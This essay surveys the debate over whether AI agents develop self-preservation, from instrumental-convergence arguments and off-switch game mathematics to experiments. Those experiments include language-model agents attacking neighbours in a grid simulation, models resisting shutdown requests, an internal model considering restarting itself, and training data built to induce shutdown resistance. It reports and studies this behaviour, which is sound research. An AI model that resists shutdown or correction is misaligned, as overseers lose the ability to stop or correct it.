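An agent that pursues a goal over many steps has to keep functioning until it reaches the goal. In 2019 several researchers argued in public about whether this would lead machines to resist shutdown, as nearly every animal resists death. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, started the argument with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. They wrote that intelligence evolved in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, and that evolution hardwired those ends into the nervous system as instincts. AI never went through natural selection, they argued, so it had no need to develop a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

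This shows that evolution is one source of self-preservation, but not that it is the only one. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) had already described another in *The Basic AI Drives*. A robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It has this reason even though nobody gave it a wish to live. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) added that such a robot would try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

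The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the general claim instrumental convergence. It holds that a wide range of final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same instrumental goals, including survival, keeping its present goals and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the case for survival as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" and defended it against LeCun and Zador on Facebook, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

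### The robot's arithmetic

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it does nothing about this, its expected reward is 0.9. It can also prevent the interruption, perhaps by locking a door behind it, at a cost of c. It is then sure to deliver the coffee and can expect 1 − c. Prevention pays when

1 − c > 0.9, or c < 0.1.

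If locking the door reduces the reward by 0.03, the robot expects a reward of 0.97 and locks the door. Survival has no value of its own in this calculation. The 0.1 is the share of the coffee reward that the robot would lose on average if it left the door unlocked.

In Russell's version, the robot could disable the person without lowering its own chance of fetching the coffee, so any chance of a shutdown gave it a reason to do so. He called this a simple mathematical observation, and he was right for the problem as he defined it. Zador's objection was in effect about c, the amount by which preventing a shutdown lowers the robot's chance of success. People might retaliate, or build other robots to guard against this one. If the robot locked the door and the household responded by unplugging it 15 per cent of the time, its chance of fetching the coffee would be at most 0.85. The example doesn't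 determine how large c is in a real house.

LeCun replied that designers would add a safeguard to the objective, much as carmakers fit brakes. If the robot also loses p whenever it interferes with its off switch, prevention is worthwhile only when c + p is below 0.1. With c at 0.03, a penalty of 0.08 is enough to deter it. But if the delivery is worth 100 instead of 1, a 10 per cent risk lowers the robot's score by 10 on average, and the same penalty makes almost no difference. The penalty also covers only the interference that the designers described. A robot that loses points for locking doors might choose a route where nobody can reach its switch. Richard Mallah similarly said in the debate that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective.

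A short-sighted robot may not bother with the door. Suppose the delivery is 20 steps away and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9. The delivery then has a weight of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and prevention is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.012. A robot that considers only the next reward would never sacrifice any of it to protect a later one.

Planning isn't necessary for self-protection, however. If people sometimes switched the robot off during training, a model-free learner would earn a reward of 0.97 on trips when it locked the door and an average of 0.9 on trips when it didn't. It could learn to lock the door as a rat learns to press a lever, without representing what the lock prevents.

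### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to give the robot a different kind of goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues analysed a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to stop it. Suppose it estimates an 80 per cent chance that she wants coffee and a 20 per cent chance that coffee would harm her because of a heart condition.

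| What the robot does | Value if she wants coffee | Value if it would harm her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers without asking | 1 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Announces its plan and waits | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because she will stop the robot only if the coffee would harm her, and in that case the robot's own goal favours stopping. The general formula for its incentive to leave the switch alone is

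Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the action's value to her, π(U) is the probability that she allows it, and E is the average over what the robot believes. Here Δ is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if she always decides correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad for her.

People make mistakes, though. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.8 − 1.2e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below a third. If the robot becomes 98 per cent sure that she wants coffee, acting is worth 0.94 and waiting 0.98 − 1.02e, so waiting is better only if e is below about 4 per cent. A robot that is certain she wants coffee will bypass her if there is any chance that she will wrongly stop it. Sometimes people would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the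 example of a driverless car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it is of little use. Designers would therefore have to keep the robot from becoming either too certain or too uncertain as it learns more about the person it serves.

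Even a suitably uncertain robot has a reason to survive. It should still protect itself from lightning, because a lightning strike is no evidence about whether anyone wants coffee. Its uncertainty does change how it responds to a person who knows something it doesn't.

### Survival as a means in animals

Survival is a means to an end in biology too. Selection favours it only as far as it helps the animal or its relatives reproduce. Most Pacific salmon stop eating on their way upstream, use up their bodies on the journey and die soon after spawning. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal to defend the hive usually leaves her barbed sting in its skin, tears her abdomen and dies. She would probably have had no young of her own, but the colony she defends raises her relatives.

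To reproduce, a salmon needs to survive only until it spawns, just as the robot needs to survive only until it delivers the coffee. Unlike the robot, however, animals often evolved a drive to survive, which works through fear and pain. Like the desire for sex, this drive persists when it no longer leads to descendants, so a man who has had a vasectomy still gets out of the way of a bus.

The coffee robot has a reason to protect itself but no drive to do so. LeCun pointed out in the Facebook debate that the reason disappears once the robot has brought the coffee, and anyone can then switch it off. That is true for one cup, but suppose the robot has to bring coffee for 30 mornings and a shutdown on the first would end the whole job. A 10 per cent risk of shutdown that morning is then an expected loss of 0.1 × 30 = 3 deliveries, and the robot would accept any smaller loss to prevent the shutdown.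 A robot with an open-ended task might never lose its reason to survive, and its behaviour could look from the outside much like that of an animal with a drive.

### Hardwired objectives and subgoals

LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than hardwired objectives do. Otherwise, he argued, non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. He and Zador had also cited orangutans in their article, along with female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. They suggested that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

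Orangutans are good evidence that intelligence doesn't always bring a drive to dominate, but they don't show that it can exist without self-preservation, since an orangutan that leaves its neighbours alone still tries to avoid dangerous falls. They also don't show that subgoals are weak. An orangutan lives mostly alone and has little to gain from dominating others, so the instrumental argument also implies that it won't try. Males do occasionally fight over females, because then they have something to gain. Subgoals can also motivate people for decades, as when they earn money, which for most of them is a means to other things.

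A subgoal's importance depends on how much it helps the agent achieve its goal and on what else the agent cares about. In the coffee example, preventing the shutdown is worth exactly 0.1. A hardwired penalty larger than that would outweigh it, as LeCun expects, but a smaller one might not.

LeCun's other replies concerned what people would do. He wrote that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they could add new terms to the objective if the machine misbehaved. If that failed, he argued, the machine would still be physically vulnerable, and people could build a second machine to neutralise it. Russell answered that Facebook had already given a powerful system the wrong objective, which was to maximise clicks. LeCun thought this proved his point, because the company had noticed the problem and changed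 the objective.

The example supports both of them, since designers do choose bad objectives and do correct them. But Facebook's software could not try to stop engineers from changing it. An agent that can foresee a change to its goal may have a reason to resist, because the change threatens its present goal just as a shutdown does. Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books, which would be one of the worst outcomes by the agent's original standards.

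Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, concluded that the dispute came down to whether people can give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of success, while Russell was not, given the stakes.

### Results for randomly chosen goals

Russell's example concerns a single goal, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated this claim precisely in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes. These specify a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. To define "most" goals, they take a reward function and count all the ways to shuffle its numbers among the states.

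For example, suppose a robot at a fork can go left, where someone will switch it off for good, or right, where it can settle in the kitchen, the garage or the garden. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four end states, and six of them give the highest reward to being off. In the other 18, a robot that maximises its average reward over an endless future goes right. With 99 places to settle instead of three, being off would be best in 1 per cent of the possible assignments.

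The theorem generalises this counting argument. Suppose that one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, with the states swapped, and that neither set shares any states with the remaining outcomes. Then the larger set is optimal for at least as many shuffles of any reward function as the smaller one. Policies that maximise average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown when it is a state with no exit and the agent could otherwise settle in any of several other states. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where, under most reward functions and the same rules, the best policy avoids being eaten by a ghost straight away.

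The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that the agent knows which state it is in, and that its policy is optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. The shutdown result also assumes that only average reward in the long run matters. If the agent cares only about the next step, the number of states it could reach later makes no difference.

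The most doubtful condition for predicting real machines is that every shuffle of the rewards counts equally. Designers don't pick rewards at random, and they could deliberately choose one of the six orders in which being off is best. Turner later argued that trained agents need not want reward, which further weakens the link between the result and real machines.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also assumes randomly chosen goals but is more sceptical. He proves that in a one-off choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. In more complicated decisions, he finds biases towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. The last bias has much the same explanation as the fork. A prize available now has to be better than every later one, so an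 agent with random desires will probably wait.

But a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to five rounds. The agent has six possible plans, and five of them begin with pulling the trigger, so if it is equally likely to adopt any of them, it will probably play. This is compatible with the theorem about Pac-Man, where dying closes off nearly everything else, because in Gallow's game the safe option also ends the agent's choices.

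Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help with many aims, but few people try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A robot that has to fetch milk as quickly as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to gather resources. This delay is the cost c in the coffee example. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that an agent may want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else, and they use nation-states as an example.

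Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and he notes that it might lead an agent to resist a shutdown intended to change its desires. That would be a problem for LeCun's plan to correct objectives as faults appear. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

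### Systems that answer when asked

The engineer Eric Drexler objects to an assumption shared by the coffee example and the theorems, that AI will behave like a creature. In *The Resource Frame* (substantially revised in January 2026), he argues that AI is better understood as a pool of capabilities. An animal that fails to maintain itself leaves no further descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else it does. Training keeps the parameter settings that do well on tasks, regardless of whether a particular system continues to exist. A single job may use dozens of models that start on demand and stop when they finish.

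Drexler accepts that convergence arguments are correct given their conditions, one of which is that a system acts on final goals rather than merely reasoning about them. A language model asked to plan a coffee delivery might list "someone switches off the robot" among the risks and then do nothing about it. Drexler also points out that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to seek out games often, or at all. This is a good reply to Omohundro's chess robot, which resists shutdown because shutdown would prevent more chess. A program that only chooses the best move in the current position has no goal of playing another game.

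The condition may be easier to meet than Drexler suggests. The coffee robot only has to aim to deliver the coffee over the next ten minutes, even if it has no lasting goal of its own, and people can give a language-model agent such a goal in a sentence. Drexler would limit the risk by dividing up the work. Some models would propose plans, people would choose between them, and other models would carry out narrow tasks with limited authority and resources. He argues that one workable design of this kind refutes the claim that every sufficiently capable AI must become dangerous. He is right, but this doesn't show that developers will choose that design over an agent that finishes the whole job without asking.

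Drexler also describes how evolution can influence machines indirectly. Language models learn from text written by people who want to go on living, and can reproduce that pattern when the context prompts it. He expects such learned patterns to be easier to change than an animal's drives, because they depend on context and don't organise everything else the system does.

Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a survival instinct, but Omohundro and Russell are right that an agent can have a reason to protect itself without one. Whether the agents that developers actually build will protect themselves is an empirical question. It depends on whether they foresee a shutdown, give enough weight to what it would prevent, and give too little weight to avoiding interference with people. Experiments that give language-model agents a chance to avoid shutdown or death can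 help answer this question, but the same self-protective act could come from a plan or from imitation. To tell these apart, experimenters could adapt the devaluation test for rats by telling the agent that nobody wants the coffee any more and seeing whether it still tries to prevent shutdown.

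## Language-model agents in a simulated world where they can die

The coffee-fetching robot has a reason to avoid shutdown only while it still has coffee to deliver. Drexler pointed out that language-model agents might also protect themselves because they imitate human writing. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked for such behaviour in a simulated world where agents could starve and could feed or kill one another.

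### Life on the grid

The world is a grid of 30 by 30 squares, modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple creatures compete for food. Each agent uses 2 units of energy to move one square and 1 to stay still, gains 50 by stepping on a food source, and dies when its energy runs out. At every step, a language model receives a text with the agent's energy, its surroundings and its notes from the last three steps, and replies with an action. Besides moving and staying, an agent can send messages, give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce an offspring.

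Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents no survival goal, but told them that an agent without energy would "die" and that they could "attack and kill" others. They also told each agent its parent, descendants and age, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". Anyone who read these prompts would take the agent for a living creature.

When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents have an intrinsic drive to reproduce. A simpler explanation is that reproduction was on the list of available actions and the agents tried it. Natural selection could not act on the growing population, because every offspring ran on the same model as its parent.

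### Starvation and poison

In the scarcity trials, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent could last about 20 steps by staying still, or about 40 by killing its neighbour straight away. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of trials, which shortened its life.

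In another task, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. Seven of the eight models always complied when the path was safe. The researchers then put a poison zone across the path and warned the agents that stepping on it would soon kill them. Compliance was then 33.3 per cent for four models and still 100 per cent for three others.

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. The standard deviations support this. Claude Sonnet 4 shared energy in 16.7 per cent of the scarcity trials, with an average of 0.333 gifts per trial and a standard deviation of 0.816. One trial with two gifts and five trials with none give exactly these figures, whereas twelve trials would give a standard deviation of 0.78 or 0.89. The results therefore look like this, in trials out of six:

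| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

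Poison clearly reduced compliance. Across all eight models, agents complied in 45 of 48 trials when the path was safe but in only 31 of 48 when poison was in the way. Comparisons between individual models are much less reliable. A model with a long-run attack rate of 20 per cent would still attack in at least three of six trials about 10 per cent of the time.

It is also unclear why some agents avoided the poison. They may have been protecting their lives, or they may have been trying to get the treasure, since an agent that dies on the way doesn't get it. The models that always complied advanced only about half as far as they did on the safe path, so many of their agents may have died before reaching the treasure. An agent could also have read the warning as an instruction to stay out.

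### One sentence about a game

Masumori and Ikegami then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt for the scarcity trials. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent. They take this as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked when the threat seemed real and mostly stopped when told it was playing a game.

The number of trials with an attack fell from five to one. If the sentence had no effect, a drop at least this large would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from three attacks to none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at three. Across all eight models, the number of trials with an attack fell from 11 to 4, so the sentence probably had some effect.

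Masumori and Ikegami think the added sentence changed how real the danger seemed, but it may instead have changed which character the model was playing. A language model continues a text in a way that fits what came before. A prompt about a starving creature with one neighbour and no food resembles the many stories in which desperate people do terrible things and feel bad about it. One agent wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." If the prompt describes a game, other continuations fit better.

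The simulation never put the model itself in danger. When an agent's energy reaches zero, GPT-4o's weights stay the same and the model goes on answering other requests. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* reports a related comparison by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall. A rabbit has to keep rebuilding its body to stay alive, and every few days it even uses its food to replace the gut lining that absorbs that food. Running from a fox protects this process. The energy in the simulation is a number in a text, and the model doesn't depend on it to keep running.

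That doesn't quite refute Masumori and Ikegami, because instincts can respond to signs of danger when there is none, as when people flinch at a film. They removed the word "kill" from the prompt and the agents behaved much the same, but the other cues remained, including mentions of death, descendants and feelings. The role explanation also needs fewer assumptions, since everyone agrees that language models can play characters.

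In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's behaviour in a fictional scenario reveals little about what it would do elsewhere. They compare the model to something like an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but may be gentle at home. This is a fair warning about contrived scenarios, but a language-model agent always works from some prompt, so it is always playing a role to some extent. If any mention of dwindling resources can make an agent act ruthlessly, people who deploy such agents need to know that, whether or not they call it an instinct.

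### Requests to stop

Death in the simulation ends only a character, but shutdown experiments threaten to end the agent's own run, which is closer to what Omohundro and Russell had in mind. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

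Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown, but less for some models than others. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they added that a shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when they told the model that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

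Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions. The models had a task and faced a shutdown that would stop them from finishing it, but they had not been told clearly which mattered more. Thorstad reports that when the DeepMind team told three leading models that shutdown came first and how to comply with it, the resistance disappeared. It did not return when the team added that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, although a drive to survive should be easiest to see in that case. When the team asked for shutdown only after a model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time.

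Ambiguity may not fully explain the resistance to shutdown. According to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, and admitted that it had no robust explanation for resistance in general. The statement might have triggered something like a wish to survive, or associations with science fiction. But it also implies that the model will never finish the maths problems, and an agent that cares only about the task has more reason to resist a permanent shutdown than a temporary one.

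Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from these results. He argues that no one would have been seriously hurt if the models had kept solving maths problems, that the evidence came from a single task, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained when instructions were clear. His point about the single task is weaker since October 2026, when Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published *ShutdownMod*, a much larger study. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on three collections of programming tasks, and gave the agents a way to check that a request came from an authorised operator. In 63,000 tests of seven recent models, the rates of non-compliance on the three collections were 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent on any collection, and xAI's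 Grok 4.6 never exceeded 0.4 per cent. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights are public, reached 11.7 per cent on one collection.

Without the check, the rates on that collection were much higher for most models, rising from 0 to 23 per cent for Fable 5 and from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen. Some of this was probably caution rather than resistance, since an agent that can't verify a request has to risk either ignoring its operator or obeying an impostor. Biyani and colleagues also planted shutdown requests in files that the agents read during their work, where an agent ought to ignore them. Fable 5 stopped in only 1 of 32 tests, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped in 26.

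When agents gave a reason for carrying on, they most often doubted the request, put the task first or said they had nearly finished. The reasons Biyani and colleagues list do not include a wish to go on existing, though a catch-all category covers 8 to 17 per cent of cases, and a stated reason may not be the real one. Some agents carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine.

Non-compliance was lowest in all three collections when agents were told that the task had been cancelled. This is close to telling the coffee robot that nobody wants coffee any more, and it fits the idea that agents carried on mainly for the sake of the task. The comparison isn't clean, because the cancellation message was also the only one of the six without an order to stop. In recorded sessions with real developers, a halt ordered by a human overseer worked almost as well (0.4 per cent non-compliance,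 against 0.3 per cent for cancellation).

The study has two further gaps. Agents could respond to a request but could not influence whether anyone made it, so an agent that would have prevented the request, given the chance, still counted as compliant. The goals also all came from prompts, and an agent might resist more for a goal it had acquired in training.

凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a recent case at OpenAI that arose outside a shutdown test. An internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a chat that an update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea, wrote handover notes and warned the researcher about the interruption. After the researcher supplied a missing access key, the model completed the move to the new environment itself. This looks mostly like an assistant trying to keep a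 project going. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider it misaligned, but thought a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

### Motives learned from text

Imitation is a third possible source of self-protective behaviour, besides evolution and instrumental reasoning. Natural selection favoured people who feared death, and those people wrote diaries, thrillers and pleas for mercy. A language model trained on such text predicts it more accurately if it assigns a high probability to a cornered character begging, bargaining or fighting. It can learn this pattern without anyone having selected it for survival.

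Masumori and Ikegami explain their own results similarly, arguing that human writing is full of reasoning about survival and that models learn it as part of sensible behaviour. Although they talk of genuine instincts, their explanation is quite close to the role explanation. The two explanations differ mainly on whether the model has made this reasoning a general habit or produces it only when a prompt calls for it.

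Imitation can also explain why some agents were generous, since people write about sacrifice as well as murder. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o may have been continuing different kinds of stories. University of California researchers similarly suggest that models that act to preserve other models may be copying people's instinct to protect those they care about (Fortune, 2026).

Prompt wording has a large effect on what language models write about survival. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), longer prompts increased the study's measure of self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while prompts that constrained the answer reduced it in most of them. The study attributes the increase to recombined fragments of human writing about survival. Both results fit Drexler's expectation that patterns learned from people will depend on context, but they concern what models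 write, which may differ from what an agent does.

An experiment that changed the training data provides better evidence that text alone can produce this behaviour. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for small sets of training examples with effects that a reader would not expect. Resistance to shutdown was one of their eight target behaviours. They found sets of about 150 questions and answers that looked like ordinary training material but made a model's answers show the target behaviour more often. Machine-learning researchers who tried to predict the effects of a sample of these sets were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models had received no reward for staying in operation. Because the search selected data that worked, it doesn't show how often this happens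 by accident.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, much as Zador and LeCun did, that AI systems will not develop a survival instinct unless people let them evolve through blind natural selection. He thinks current development is more like the breeding of domestic animals, because people choose which systems to keep and favour obedient ones. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL begs for its life while an astronaut disconnects it. Boudry sees such scenes as people projecting animal instincts onto machines.

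He may well be right about instincts, but language models' training data presumably includes a great deal of writing about HAL, and so includes the projection. A model could plead like HAL because it has learned how such scenes go, and it could also act on what it has learned if someone gives it the tools.

### The chimpanzee who signed for an orange

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers taught sign language to apes and believed they were close to conversing with them. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his chimpanzee, Nim, but when he systematically analysed recordings of their sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, had likewise been picking up unintended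 cues from its trainer. Nim's longest "sentence" ran to 16 signs, mostly repetitions of "give", "me", "eat" and "orange", perhaps because he had learned that signing more brought the orange sooner.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see similar mistakes in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want. They object that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions, don't decide in advance what would count as evidence, and describe models too freely as "willing" or "pretending". Masumori and Ikegami's study is open to some of these objections, since the apologetic killer is a memorable anecdote. Asking an agent for its feelings and reading its answer as a sign of an inner life also resembles what Nim's trainers did.

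For shutdown studies, Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control with a harmless cover story. Researchers could instruct a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If its choice of dessert varies as much as its choice between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown experiment has shown only that conflicting instructions produce inconsistent behaviour.

One objection is that scheming could be so dangerous that even weak evidence should count. Summerfield and colleagues reply that high stakes may justify precautions, but shouldn't change anyone's assessment of whether scheming exists. They concede that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, improve quickly, so careful research may arrive too late to be useful.

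Their criticisms apply less to the study by Biyani and colleagues, which counts outcomes over thousands of tests and compares several conditions. But models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each conversation was to be a test. The average estimate was 0.95 or higher for the two sets of benchmark tasks and 0.79 for the sessions with real developers. If the agents also noticed they were being tested, their low rates of non-compliance may not carry over to ordinary use.

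### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

A small change to the grid would help to separate imitation, instruction-following and instrumental reasoning. Suppose an agent has to carry a treasure home as quickly as possible. Home is 10 squares away, so the trip costs 20 units of energy, and there is food two squares off the route. An agent that starts with 12 units will die on the way unless it stops to eat. An agent that starts with 22 will get home and die soon afterwards, like a salmon that lasts just long enough to spawn. Experimenters could vary the starting energy, the wording and the orders separately, and count how often the agent makes the detour. If it reliably does so with 12 units and the original wording, the explanations predict different effects:

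| Change | Imitation of human motives | Instruction-following | Instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It starts with 22 units instead of 12 | Still makes the detour | Still makes it, if it reads the warning about death as an order | Goes straight home |
| A "turn counter" replaces energy, death and feelings | Makes the detour less often | Little change | Little change |
| The prompt forbids detours | May still make it | Goes straight home | May still make it with 12 units |

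Six trials per version would be far too few. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the standard error of an observed rate is about 20 percentage points with six trials and 5 points with a hundred. The results might also be mixed, because a model could follow instructions most of the time and still be swayed by talk of death. A model may also recognise a survival story even in neutral words, and the second change would then make imitation look weaker than it is.

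If an agent still made the detour with 22 units, neutral wording and an explicit order not to, that would be the best evidence so far that it has a survival goal of its own. Experimenters could then check whether the agent favours itself or whichever system is already running. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a suitable test, in which a model must recommend keeping or replacing an AI system, once in the role of the current system and once as the replacement, with the same performance figures both times. If it recommends keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second, its recommendation depends on which system it is supposed to be. People defend their own jobs in much the same way, so this test would also need a neutrally worded version.

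## Wild and bred animals, and what selection among AI systems favours

Zador and LeCun argued that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI is going through natural selection now. Developers release many systems, customers keep some and drop others, and the next systems resemble the ones that sold. Hendrycks concludes that the most successful systems will tend to be selfish. His claim is about a population of systems over many generations, so it is separate from how reward affects a single model during training.

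### The argument

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals in a population must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Where all three hold, evolution by natural selection follows, whether the individuals are birds, languages or web browsers. AI meets all three conditions. AI agents can differ in their goals, knowledge and skill at planning. Developers build new versions by adjusting old ones and reusing the data and designs that worked. Companies and armed forces adopt the agents that help them beat their rivals.

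Hendrycks next argues that selection usually favours selfish traits. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by another male, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. These killings account for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made lions care for every cub would not last long. Hendrycks expects something similar among AI agents. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better and other companies copy it. Companies that refuse to copy it lose business to those that do. Hendrycks expects the most influential agents to end up deceptive, power-seeking and hard to switch off.

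A trait is "selfish" here if it helps its carrier's information to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the carrier's motive. An AI system that puts people out of work can count as selfish even if it has no concept of a person. So can a honeybee that dies defending the relatives in her hive. Hendrycks acknowledges that selfishness in this sense doesn't always involve self-preservation or a search for power. His forecast of deceptive agents that resist shutdown therefore needs the further premise that these particular traits will spread.

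He cites the Price equation in support, and it makes the gap easy to see. It gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wδ) / w̄

Here z is an individual's trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and δ is the difference between its copies' trait and its own. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes made in copying. Suppose half of a population of agents follow the looser rule about the law (z = 1) and half follow the strict one (z = 0). Agents with the looser rule leave 1.2 copies each, and those with the strict rule leave 1. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero and the first is 0.05 / 1.1 = 0.045, so the looser rule's share rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent. After 20 generations it is about 97 per cent.

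But suppose that customers drop agents they catch breaking the law, so that agents with the looser rule leave only 0.8 copies each. The covariance is then negative, and the looser rule's share falls to 44.4 per cent in one generation. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which rule will spread.

### Tame foxes

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that people have bred many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression. Dogs that attack someone are often killed, or at least kept from breeding. This selection meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and it produces meek dogs. Breeders of fighting dogs selected for aggression instead, and their dogs became aggressive.

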